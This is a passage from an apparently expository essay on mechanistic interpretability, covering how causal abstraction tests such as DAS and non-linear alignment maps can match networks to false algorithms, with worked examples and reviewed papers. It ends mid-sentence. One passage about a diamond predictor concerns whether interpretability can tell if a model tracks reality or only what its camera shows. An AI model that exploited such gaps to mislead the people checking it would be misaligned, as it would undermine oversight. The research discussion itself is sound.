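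These numbers may not apply to language models. The count fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to four, perhaps because learning more tasks leaves a network less spare capacity, and language models learn far more tasks than that. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would. They also point out that IIA is a weaker test than the theory behind it, which requires an account of the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out.

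Several matching algorithms can all be true if they describe the network at different levels. For example, "GPT-2 adds three numbers" is compatible with "GPT-2 adds the first two numbers, then the third". But some matches are at the same level, like the explanations of the same behaviour that Méloux and colleagues compared, and two placements of one variable are different claims about where the network computes it. We could instead require only that an explanation let us predict and control the network, and then any perfect match would do. Geiger and colleagues come close to this view. They accept that a network may implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, and would choose among them by how well each explains the network's behaviour beyond the cases tested.

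Another approach is to treat equivalent explanations as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas above are one interpretation, since any unit that encodes "A or B" also encodes "neither".

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an indirect test. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be closer to the second about as often as it is closer to its own original. They measure closeness by how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into the other's. The score is near 1 when the networks are indistinguishable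 by this measure and near 0 when variants are always closer to their own original.

They tried it on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, with 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Variants of the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the two families use different mechanisms for this task. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

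The method can therefore show that two networks work alike without anyone saying how they work. It helps less when two algorithms both pass the test for one network. Grouping removes duplicates such as the XOR formulas, but if the remaining algorithms differ, the researcher still has to choose between them.

### Two inputs that always agree

In the next example, the test accepts a description that names the wrong cause. The low-level model has five variables. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are inputs, $X_3$ copies $X_1$, $X_4$ copies $X_2$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so the second input has no effect on the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

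The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. We match $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to the output, which is correct, but we match $Y_1$ to $X_2$, the input that does nothing. Then we compare the models with and without an intervention on the middle variable:

| Inputs | Middle variable | Low-level $(X_2, X_3, X_5)$ | High-level $(Y_1, Y_2, Y_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
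| (0, 0) | left alone | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | fixed at 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | left alone | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | fixed at 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0), outside the range | left alone | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The models agree on every input that occurs, so the test accepts a description in which $X_2$ causes the output. Only an input like (1, 0) reveals the mistake.

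One could object that the description should simply state when it holds, in this case when the two inputs are equal. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and we want to be able to explain the typical case. The puzzle's author accepts that adding the condition would make the predictions correct, but not the explanation, because $X_1$ is what makes the output 1 even when both inputs are 1.

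Another objection is that every test depends on its inputs. For any network that matches an algorithm on a finite set of inputs, we can build another that behaves identically on that set and differently on one other input. The author agrees with this too, but says that the complaint is narrower and concerns getting the mechanism wrong on the inputs that were tested.

The author seems to be right about that, and the table shows how it happens. The false claim is that $X_2$ drives $X_3$, but the test never changes $X_2$ without also changing $X_1$. Because the test intervenes on the middle variable, it provides causal evidence for the link from that variable to the output. For the link from the input to the middle variable, it provides only a correlation, as a probe would.

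## Why can almost any network be matched to almost any algorithm?

In the last example, a false description passed because two inputs always agreed, and a wider range of inputs would have exposed it. The alignment map is the invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates before a swap, and it can produce false matches that no input exposes. DAS restricts this map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not, and anyone who suspects that a network encodes a concept non-linearly has a reason to allow other functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every invertible function is allowed, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task.

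### What the theorem assumes

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts qualify, and so do images of a fixed size, because each pixel has a limited number of values.
2. No layer loses information. Two different inputs always give different hidden states, at every layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state makes the network give that answer without a tie.
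4. The network has enough neurons in the right order. Each inner variable of the algorithm can have its own neuron, with causes placed before their effects, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

The theorem is about input-restricted abstraction, the kind researchers test in practice. None of its assumptions concern how the network reaches its answer.

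Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights meets the second assumption with probability 1. For two inputs to give the same hidden state, some weight would have to equal one exact number, which a random draw from a continuous range almost never does. The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because the model may be unable to rank some tokens first for any input. Earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite suggests that this is rarely a problem in practice.

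The tiny hand-written network for the matching task loses information, which rules out some false matches. Its first layer computes only differences, so the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) give the same hidden state. If an algorithm stores the first object in an inner variable, moving that object from (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0) should make the first pair differ and change the output from 1 to 0. But because the two hidden states are identical, replacing any part of one with the same part of the other changes nothing, whatever the map. The network still outputs 1, so the algorithm fails the test.

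### A false match for four inputs

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose a network should answer 1 only when both its binary inputs are 1. Its two hidden units copy the inputs, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and it outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.5. Someone proposes that it uses a more roundabout algorithm:

$$V = [x_1 \ne x_2], \qquad \text{output} = [x_1 = 1 \text{ and } V = 0].$$

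This algorithm is also right on all four inputs, but nothing in the network computes whether the inputs differ. It fails the usual tests. Swapping $h_2$ gives the predicted output for 12 of the 16 base-source pairs, which is no better than swapping nothing, and no rotation does so for all 16.

With an unrestricted map, the algorithm can score 100%. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and use a map that sends the hidden state for input $n$ to the coordinates $(n, n)$. We assign the first coordinate to $V$ and leave the second unassigned. Either coordinate alone identifies the input.

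A swap takes the first coordinate from the source $s$ and the second from the base $b$, which gives $(s, b)$. When the two inputs are the same, this is an ordinary hidden state and the network gives the correct answer. The network never produces the other 12 pairs, which are mixtures, so we are free to decide which hidden state each one stands for. The table shows the output the algorithm requires for each pair, with the unmixed pairs in brackets.

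| Base input | Source 1: (0, 0), $V=0$ | Source 2: (0, 1), $V=1$ | Source 3: (1, 0), $V=1$ | Source 4: (1, 1), $V=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (0, 0) | (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: (0, 1) | 0 | (0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0) | 1 |
| 4: (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1) |

Three mixed pairs need the output 1. We let them stand for the hidden states (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0), which no input produces and whose sums are all above 1.5. The other nine need the output 0, so we let them stand for (−1, 0), (−2, 0), ..., (−9, 0). A few other points have to move to make room, and the rest of the plane stays where it is.

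Now suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0). In the algorithm, $V$ changes from 1 to 0, and since $x_1$ is 1, the answer changes from 0 to 1. In the network, the swap changes the base's coordinates from (3, 3) to (1, 3). The inverse map converts these into the hidden state (5, 0), and the network outputs 1, though it normally outputs 0 for both inputs. It outputs 1 here because whoever wrote the map worked out the required answer in advance and picked a hidden state that produces it. The swap only appears to have moved the information "these inputs are equal" from the source run to the base run.

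The same method works for any inner variable. The pair $(s, b)$ identifies both inputs, so it determines what any algorithm would output after the swap, and we only need to reassign the 12 mixed pairs to match a new algorithm. The algorithm with $V = x_2$ and output $[x_1 = 1 \text{ and } V = 1]$ describes what this network actually does, and it scores 100%, the same as the false one. An algorithm with two inner variables needs three coordinates, which give 64 combinations, of which 60 are mixtures.

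### From four inputs to an endless list

The full proof has to handle infinitely many inputs and several layers. It gives each input its own real number as a code, which is possible because the inputs can be listed and the real numbers outnumber any list. The mixed states can also be listed, even when we include recursive swaps. For each mixed state, the proof needs an unused hidden state with the right output. The third assumption supplies one hidden state for each answer. Because the network is continuous, all sufficiently close hidden states give the same answer. These nearby states also outnumber any list, so an unused one is always available.

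The proof then works through the network layer by layer. The spare neuron in each layer carries the complete code forward, so every later layer can recover the input and the effects of any earlier swaps. This is why the proof requires that no layer lose information.

The alignment map has to be invertible, but the proof doesn't require it to be continuous. In the example, the map sends the hidden state (5, 0) to the coordinates (1, 3) and leaves (5.001, 0) where it is. With only four inputs, we could use a continuous map instead, since a continuous stretching of the plane can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size. With infinitely many inputs, the proof doesn't guarantee that a continuous map exists, and almost identical hidden states may get unrelated codes. Sutter and colleagues describe the map, which is in effect a lookup table, as a form of extreme overfitting.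 They point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

### Can a computer learn these maps?

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged, so a search can only choose which neurons to swap. The linear map is the one DAS uses. The third is a reversible network, which splits the hidden state in half and repeatedly adds to each half a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes the steps exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes this map more powerful.

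They first repeated the original DAS experiment on the matching task. Scores were generally lowest with the identity map. With linear maps, the algorithms that compare pairs scored well at first and much lower in the third layer, as in the original experiment. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, these algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the network being studied keeps the two relations.

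Even before training, when the network's weights were still random, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with both relations. Guessing scores about 50% on this task. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

The exception was an algorithm whose inner variable is the identity of the first object. Its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist if the network keeps the information, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network does. They compared the hidden states for 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two that were the same. But some were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the hidden states of inputs that agreed on both relations was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that did not. A map therefore has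 to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object.

The reversible network probably lacked the capacity for this. It got more than 99% of its training swaps right when there were only 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when it was trained on the full set of 1,280,000. The failure therefore depends on the size of the map as well as on the network under study, and a larger map might succeed.

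A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair match and at least one of the outer pairs match too. If $P$, $Q$ and $R$ say whether the first, middle and last pair match, two algorithms for this are

$$(P \land Q) \lor (Q \land R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \land (P \lor R),$$

where $\land$ means "and". The inner variables of the left-hand algorithm are $P \land Q$ and $Q \land R$, while those of the right-hand one are $Q$ and $P \lor R$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the left-hand variables in particular neurons of its second layer, by including swaps in the training itself, and another to hold the right-hand ones.

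The correct algorithm scored higher in both networks when the match used neurons or linear maps. In the network trained on the left-hand algorithm, that algorithm scored about 100% from the second layer on and the other about 75%. In the other network, the correct algorithm scored about 100% and the wrong one about 65%. With a reversible network as the map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

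This result is the most damaging, because we know that one match is right, yet it no longer scores higher than the wrong one. The wrong match also can't be a mere relabelling of the right one. If $P \land Q$ and $Q \land R$ are both false, we can't tell whether $Q$ is true, yet a perfect score for the right-hand algorithm requires the value of $Q$. The map must have recovered it from other traces of the inputs in the hidden state.

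### Language models that cannot do the task

The same thing happened with the Pythia language models, whose developers also released copies from throughout training. The task was the kind of sentence completion that Sun and Toneva used. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and it answers with the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

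Only the two larger models learned the task. But with reversible networks as maps, IIA was at or near 100% for untrained models of all four sizes. An untrained model predicts next words more or less at random, so it can hardly contain a procedure for working out who received the mango. After training, the two models that were too small to learn the task scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the hidden states of such small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder for a map to recover.

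The copies from different stages of training show how much the result depends on the map. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. A four-layer one mostly did too, apart from a dip around step 1,000, while maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. The linear map therefore looks like the more trustworthy test, and Sutter and colleagues say they are drawn to that conclusion but cannot justify it formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have been learning part of the task.

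A researcher could easily miss these matches. For the smallest untrained model, the loss stopped improving between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps of training the map, then suddenly dropped. Someone who stopped during this plateau would have reported that no match exists. The search also failed for one of five separately trained versions of the largest model, even though that version could do the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to poor training of the map.

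The test sentences in these experiments were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the match with the untrained model disappeared, even with a reversible network. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the paper's clearest sign that the two matches differ. The false match relied on particular names, while the match with the trained model captured something more general.

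### Why the theorem's limits don't help much

Some of these experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The objects in the matching task come from a continuous range, so no list could include them all, and untrained networks do not solve the task. False matches did not become rare in these experiments.

The four-input example shows why even a network that cannot do the task can match the algorithm on most pairs. The fifth assumption matters only when the swap leaves an ordinary hidden state in place, as it does when the base and source are the same input. Suppose the network got all four inputs wrong but could still produce each answer from some hidden state. The map would fail on the four pairs that use the same input twice and pass on the other 12. With 1,000 inputs, only 1,000 of the million pairs use the same input twice, so the same construction would score at least 99.9% on a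 network that gets every input wrong. With many inputs, the fifth assumption therefore has almost no effect on the score, even though it seems to tie the match to the network's abilities.

A computer stores every number with finite precision, so in practice even continuous inputs can be listed. But the hidden states can then be listed too, and the proof relies on there being too many of them to list. No real network therefore meets the assumptions exactly. The theorem explains why we should expect false matches, and the experiments provide the evidence that people can find them.

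Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly. If we allow more powerful maps, a good score may reflect what the map can compute rather than what the network computes, and we have no principled way to decide how much power is too much. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem, since a complex probe can memorise the labels it should be detecting, and they never settled how complex a probe should be.

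### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. If thinking is a kind of computation, we need to know what it takes for a brain, or anything else, to carry out a particular computation. The simplest answer is that there must be a mapping from its physical states to computational states under which the physical states occur in the order the computation's rules require.

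Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a limited number of states and has rules for which state comes next. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. Shagrir explains that if such claims were right, a rock and a human would have the same computational organisation, which threatens the idea that having a mind means having the right computational organisation.

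We can match almost any system to almost any algorithm if we choose the mapping after seeing the system's states. A traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock's atoms are never arranged the same way twice, so over a few seconds it passes through four distinct states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we let $r_1$ and $r_4$ stand for green, $r_2$ for amber and $r_3$ for red, the rock goes through the same sequence as the traffic light.

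Chalmers (1994) answered in *On implementing a computation* that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. His account uses automata whose state is a list of separate components. The physical system must divide into parts, one for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, which doesn't guarantee that "green" would have come next if we had put the rock into its "red" state earlier. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) concluded that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a better theory of implementation.

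Most philosophers who responded took a similar approach. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve of them and observes that they generally agree a bare mapping is not enough and add further constraints. In 2002, Bishop replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with a weaker version of Putnam's claim that covers only a limited period.

The theorem about neural networks applies to fewer systems than Putnam's claim but is harder to dismiss. It requires a system that takes in inputs, preserves all the information in them and produces answers, so it doesn't apply to walls. But where it applies, the match between network and algorithm passes the kind of test that the rock fails. When we intervene on the network in the four-input example, its output changes as the algorithm predicts in all 16 cases. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, call the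 theorem an even stronger triviality argument and think it probably applies to all the earlier causal accounts of implementation.

A follower of Chalmers could object that the new coordinates are not parts of the network, since each of them depends on every neuron in the layer. If "parts" has to mean separate groups of neurons, the theorem no longer applies. But rotated coordinates also depend on many neurons, so that definition would also rule out the match that DAS found in the network trained on the matching task. The objector would have to explain why a rotated coordinate counts as a part and a scrambled one does not.

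Another objection is that the map does most of the computing. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, contends that such thought experiments fail as a matter of computational complexity. A similar objection applies to the lookup table, because writing it for 1,000 inputs requires working out the algorithm's answer for 999,000 mixed pairs. After the swap, the network performs only the last step, which in the four-input example means comparing a sum with 1.5. This objection seems right for the map in the proof. It is less decisive against the learned maps, which are far smaller than such a table and still matched the wrong algorithm on new inputs.

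### Is implementation cheap?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the definition of implementation that leads to it. They hold that causal explanation is about control and about what would happen if things were different, and that an unrestricted match provides both. For any change we could make to the algorithm, the map specifies a change to the network with the same effect on the output, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They therefore count such a match as implementation in their minimal sense, though it may explain very little.

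They illustrate this with another circuit for the matching task. It has two inner variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair match, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step. The output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on anything. Now define

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = [D_1 = D_2].$$

These new variables behave exactly like those in the psychologists' algorithm. With inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so $B_2 = 0$, which is correct because the inputs in the second pair differ.

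Suppose we set $B_1$ to 0 and keep $B_2$ at 0. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to 1. In the circuit, $D_1$ becomes 0, and to keep $B_2$ at 0 we have to make $D_2$ different from $D_1$, so $D_2$ becomes 1. The answer changes as predicted, but only because the intervention overwrote it. Geiger and colleagues grant that many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm. They think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

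They argue that if we cared only about one system and a fixed set of inputs, it would be hard to see what more we could demand. But we usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined. For example, a child who uses the psychologists' algorithm for shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows, if they can tell "up" from "down". A match helps us predict such behavior only if the states it picks out are native to how the system works.

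The claim about control is correct, but this kind of control doesn't help explain what the network was doing before the intervention. Anyone who can write an arbitrary hidden state into a network can already make it give any answer it is capable of giving. The algorithm then supplies labels for choosing among those answers, and a false algorithm's labels work as well as a true one's. Such labels may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network.

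Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem to results that people usually welcome, which show that any agent that performs well enough must contain some corresponding internal structure. This comparison is hard to defend because in those results the structure follows from good performance, whereas even a network that gets every answer wrong can be matched almost perfectly to an algorithm.

The evidence is mixed for their main point, that a poor match will fail on new inputs. They write that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but most of the other searches succeeded. The match with the untrained model failed on new names, which supports their point. But in the networks with a known algorithm, the wrong algorithm scored close to 100% on fresh inputs. Success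 on more examples of the same kind is therefore not enough to make a match explanatory.

Geiger and colleagues have in mind a more demanding test, with new kinds of input and further training. The networks with a known algorithm would be a good place to try it. One could train both maps on objects from one range of numbers, test them on another range, and see whether the correct algorithm gives more accurate predictions. If it did, that would be evidence that prediction can separate good matches from bad ones even when the maps are powerful. If both algorithms predicted equally well, it would be harder to say why one is the better explanation.

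The minimal sense of implementation is too weak to help the owners of the diamond. As long as the predictor's hidden states differ between scenarios, some map will match them to an algorithm with a variable for "the diamond is in the room", and another will match them to one with a variable for "the camera shows a diamond". Both matches would count as implementation, whatever the predictor computes. To learn anything from a match, the owners have to limit which maps they accept. The usual choice is linear maps, although *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear maps can produce false matches too.

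## Do linear maps rule out false matches?

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, so DAS, which allows only rotations, avoids the construction behind the theorem about unrestricted maps. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether it also avoids false matches of other kinds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, started the disagreement with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

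$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ also holds the input, but it is inert because the output does not depend on it. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping $h_3$ makes the output 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also makes the output 5. This swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden state, changing it from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in the inert unit, $h_1$, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant unit, $h_2$. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% even though the direction leaves out $h_3$, the only unit the network uses.

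### A false match in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task described earlier. After "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the right answer is "Ann". Earlier research found that the model encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. A few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, use this to copy the other name. If we replace the encoded position with the opposite one, the model should predict "Tom".

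They used DAS to search two parts of layer 8 for a single direction that carries the position. One was the residual stream, the main channel between layers. The other was the hidden units of the feedforward block, which reads from the stream, processes what it reads and adds the result back. Earlier research suggested that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space don't affect its output.

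The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it has reversed on average.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block: all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feedforward block: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
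| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feedforward block, most of the effect depends on the inert part of the direction. Swapping all the hidden units, including any position variable stored there, slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects, as we would expect if DAS had found something the model uses.

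The feedforward block may instead contain two directions that both carry the position and whose effects normally cancel, so that swapping one alone reveals its effect. The numbers are compatible with this reading. In the three-unit network, for example, the sum and the difference of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two such directions. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely for the feedforward block, mainly because DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers. They argue that similar directions should exist in nearly every feedforward block between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task.

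### Is an inert part a sign of a false match?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, pointed out that the direction everyone accepts in the three-unit network, $h_3$ by itself, also has an inert part. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so raising $h_3$ by 0.8 and lowering $h_2$ by 0.4 leaves it unchanged. We can therefore split the accepted direction into an inert part and a part that affects the output:

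$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

If we remove the inert part and swap along what remains, the output for base 1 and source 5 is 1.8 instead of 5. The swap keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test that exposed the direction in GPT-2 would also reject the correct answer here.

This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1 before swapping. The output is then 5, so the accepted direction passes. This contradicts the reply's prediction that rescaling would make the result worse. But the false direction passes too, because a single output number depends on only one direction of the hidden state, and both candidates have a component along it. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

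The general point in the reply does not depend on this example. Real inputs make hidden states vary along both inert and effective directions, so a direction that tracks this variation accurately may have an inert part. A large drop after removing the inert part is a reason to suspect a false match, but doesn't prove one.

Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the feedforward block flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would call a failure to find anything. They note that the other measure, the reduction in the model's preference for the right name, can mislead because a fall in that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it rarely flips an answer alone. Both points seem right. Nobody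 using the usual standard of IIA would have reported this direction as a match, but a researcher comparing effects on probabilities might have.

The second experiment in the original paper used DAS on GPT-2 XL to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Swaps along the learned directions often worked, but they stopped working when the inert parts of those directions were removed. The experiment had a more serious weakness, which was that DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction matches an uninteresting algorithm, "give the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

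The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward block. Geiger, who helped write the reply, also co-wrote the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. It also recommends searching in the residual stream, where everything the model passes on at that token has to go through the swapped state. The reply treats directions like the one in the feedforward block as real facts about a network's geometry. They may be, but such directions also exist when the weights are random, so finding one doesn't show what the block has learned.

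### Swaps that create unnatural states

The false swap in the three-unit network produced the hidden state (3, 2, 1), though $h_2$ is 0 on every real input. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often interventions create states that the network never reaches by itself, and when this matters.

Swapping coordinates between hidden states often produces a state the network would not reach naturally. Suppose a network's hidden states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape other than a box lined up with the axes, some swap gives a point outside the shape. They also measured the effect in trained models for three common methods, including Boundless DAS.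 In each case, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves.

Many of these differences are harmless. A change along an inert direction has no effect on later layers. Neither does a swap that replaces one positive value with another, if those layers use only the quantity's sign.

Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful case with a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three rectified units, which output 0 unless their total input is positive. The network answers A if any unit is active. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, class B inputs activate none, and no input activates the third. A common way to change the answer from B to A is to add the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. When they did this to one of the B inputs, the answer changed to A, but only because the third unit became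 active, while the first two stayed at 0. The intervention therefore produced the predicted output through a mechanism that no real input uses.

That route can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third possible answer, C, which wins when a separate context value is high enough. In natural states the value has to exceed 1.25, but in the altered state 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the difference.

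An intervention that puts the network in an unnatural state can still steer it to A, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

To reduce this problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that keeps each altered state close to the average of natural states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a version of the Boundless DAS experiment on price ranges, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training only on a variant of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also transferred better to classes left out of training. Smaller distances make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

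### Parasite features

The false matches described so far relied on an inert direction or an unnatural state. *Parasite Features*, the 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues, describes a type that needs neither, only two directions in the same layer. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. A steering direction controls the output. The network gives one answer when the hidden state lies far enough one way along this direction, and another answer when it lies far enough the opposite way. A parasite feature is a false match that links the two directions although the network doesn't.

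One example uses a deliberately absurd rule of grammar, in which "The man next to the counter" should be followed by "is" and "The woman next to the counter" by "are". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the subject's gender, which decides whether the verb is singular or plural. No competent model of English works like this. But such a model probably represents the subject's gender, which it needs to choose between "he" and "she", and it has some direction that controls verb number.

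Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first encodes gender, with −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine. The second encodes number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The network outputs a plural verb when the second coordinate is positive, and the first has no effect on the verb. All the subjects in the test are singular, so "the man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1).

Now we swap along the 45° direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with "the woman" as source and "the man" as base. The two states differ by (4, 0). A swap along this direction copies half of that difference into each coordinate, so the base becomes

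$$(-2, -1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1),$$

and the network picks a plural verb. It looks as if changing the subject's gender changed the verb. Here are all four combinations:

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | (−2, −1) | Singular | Singular |
| Man | Woman | (0, 1) | Plural | Plural |
| Woman | Man | (0, −3) | Singular | Singular |
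| Woman | Woman | (2, −1) | Singular | Plural |

The last row fails because swapping one feminine subject for another changes nothing, so the network gives its usual singular verb, while the algorithm requires a plural. If we score all four combinations equally, the IIA is 75%, compared with 50% for doing nothing. To get a perfect score, we would have to leave out the same-gender swaps or count them as passes when the output stays the same. Sutter and colleagues do the latter in training, where the target for same-gender pairs is no change.

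By the strict definition, the absurd algorithm is not an abstraction of the network, because the network doesn't follow the rule on ordinary inputs. With unrestricted maps, that failure hardly affects the score, since only swaps between identical inputs are certain to fail. With a linear map, swaps between *any* two feminine subjects fail in this example. Linear maps therefore give some protection against matching an algorithm to a network that can't do the task, but less when the network does the task by some other method.

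### How far apart must the groups be?

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an invertible linear map can always link the two directions. Unlike a rotation, such a map allows a swap to measure the difference between source and base along one direction and add a multiple of it, $\lambda$, along another. For each unit of difference in gender, the swap moves the state $\lambda$ units along the steering direction.

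The multiple has to satisfy two requirements. A swap between groups must move the state far enough to change the output, and a swap within a group must not:

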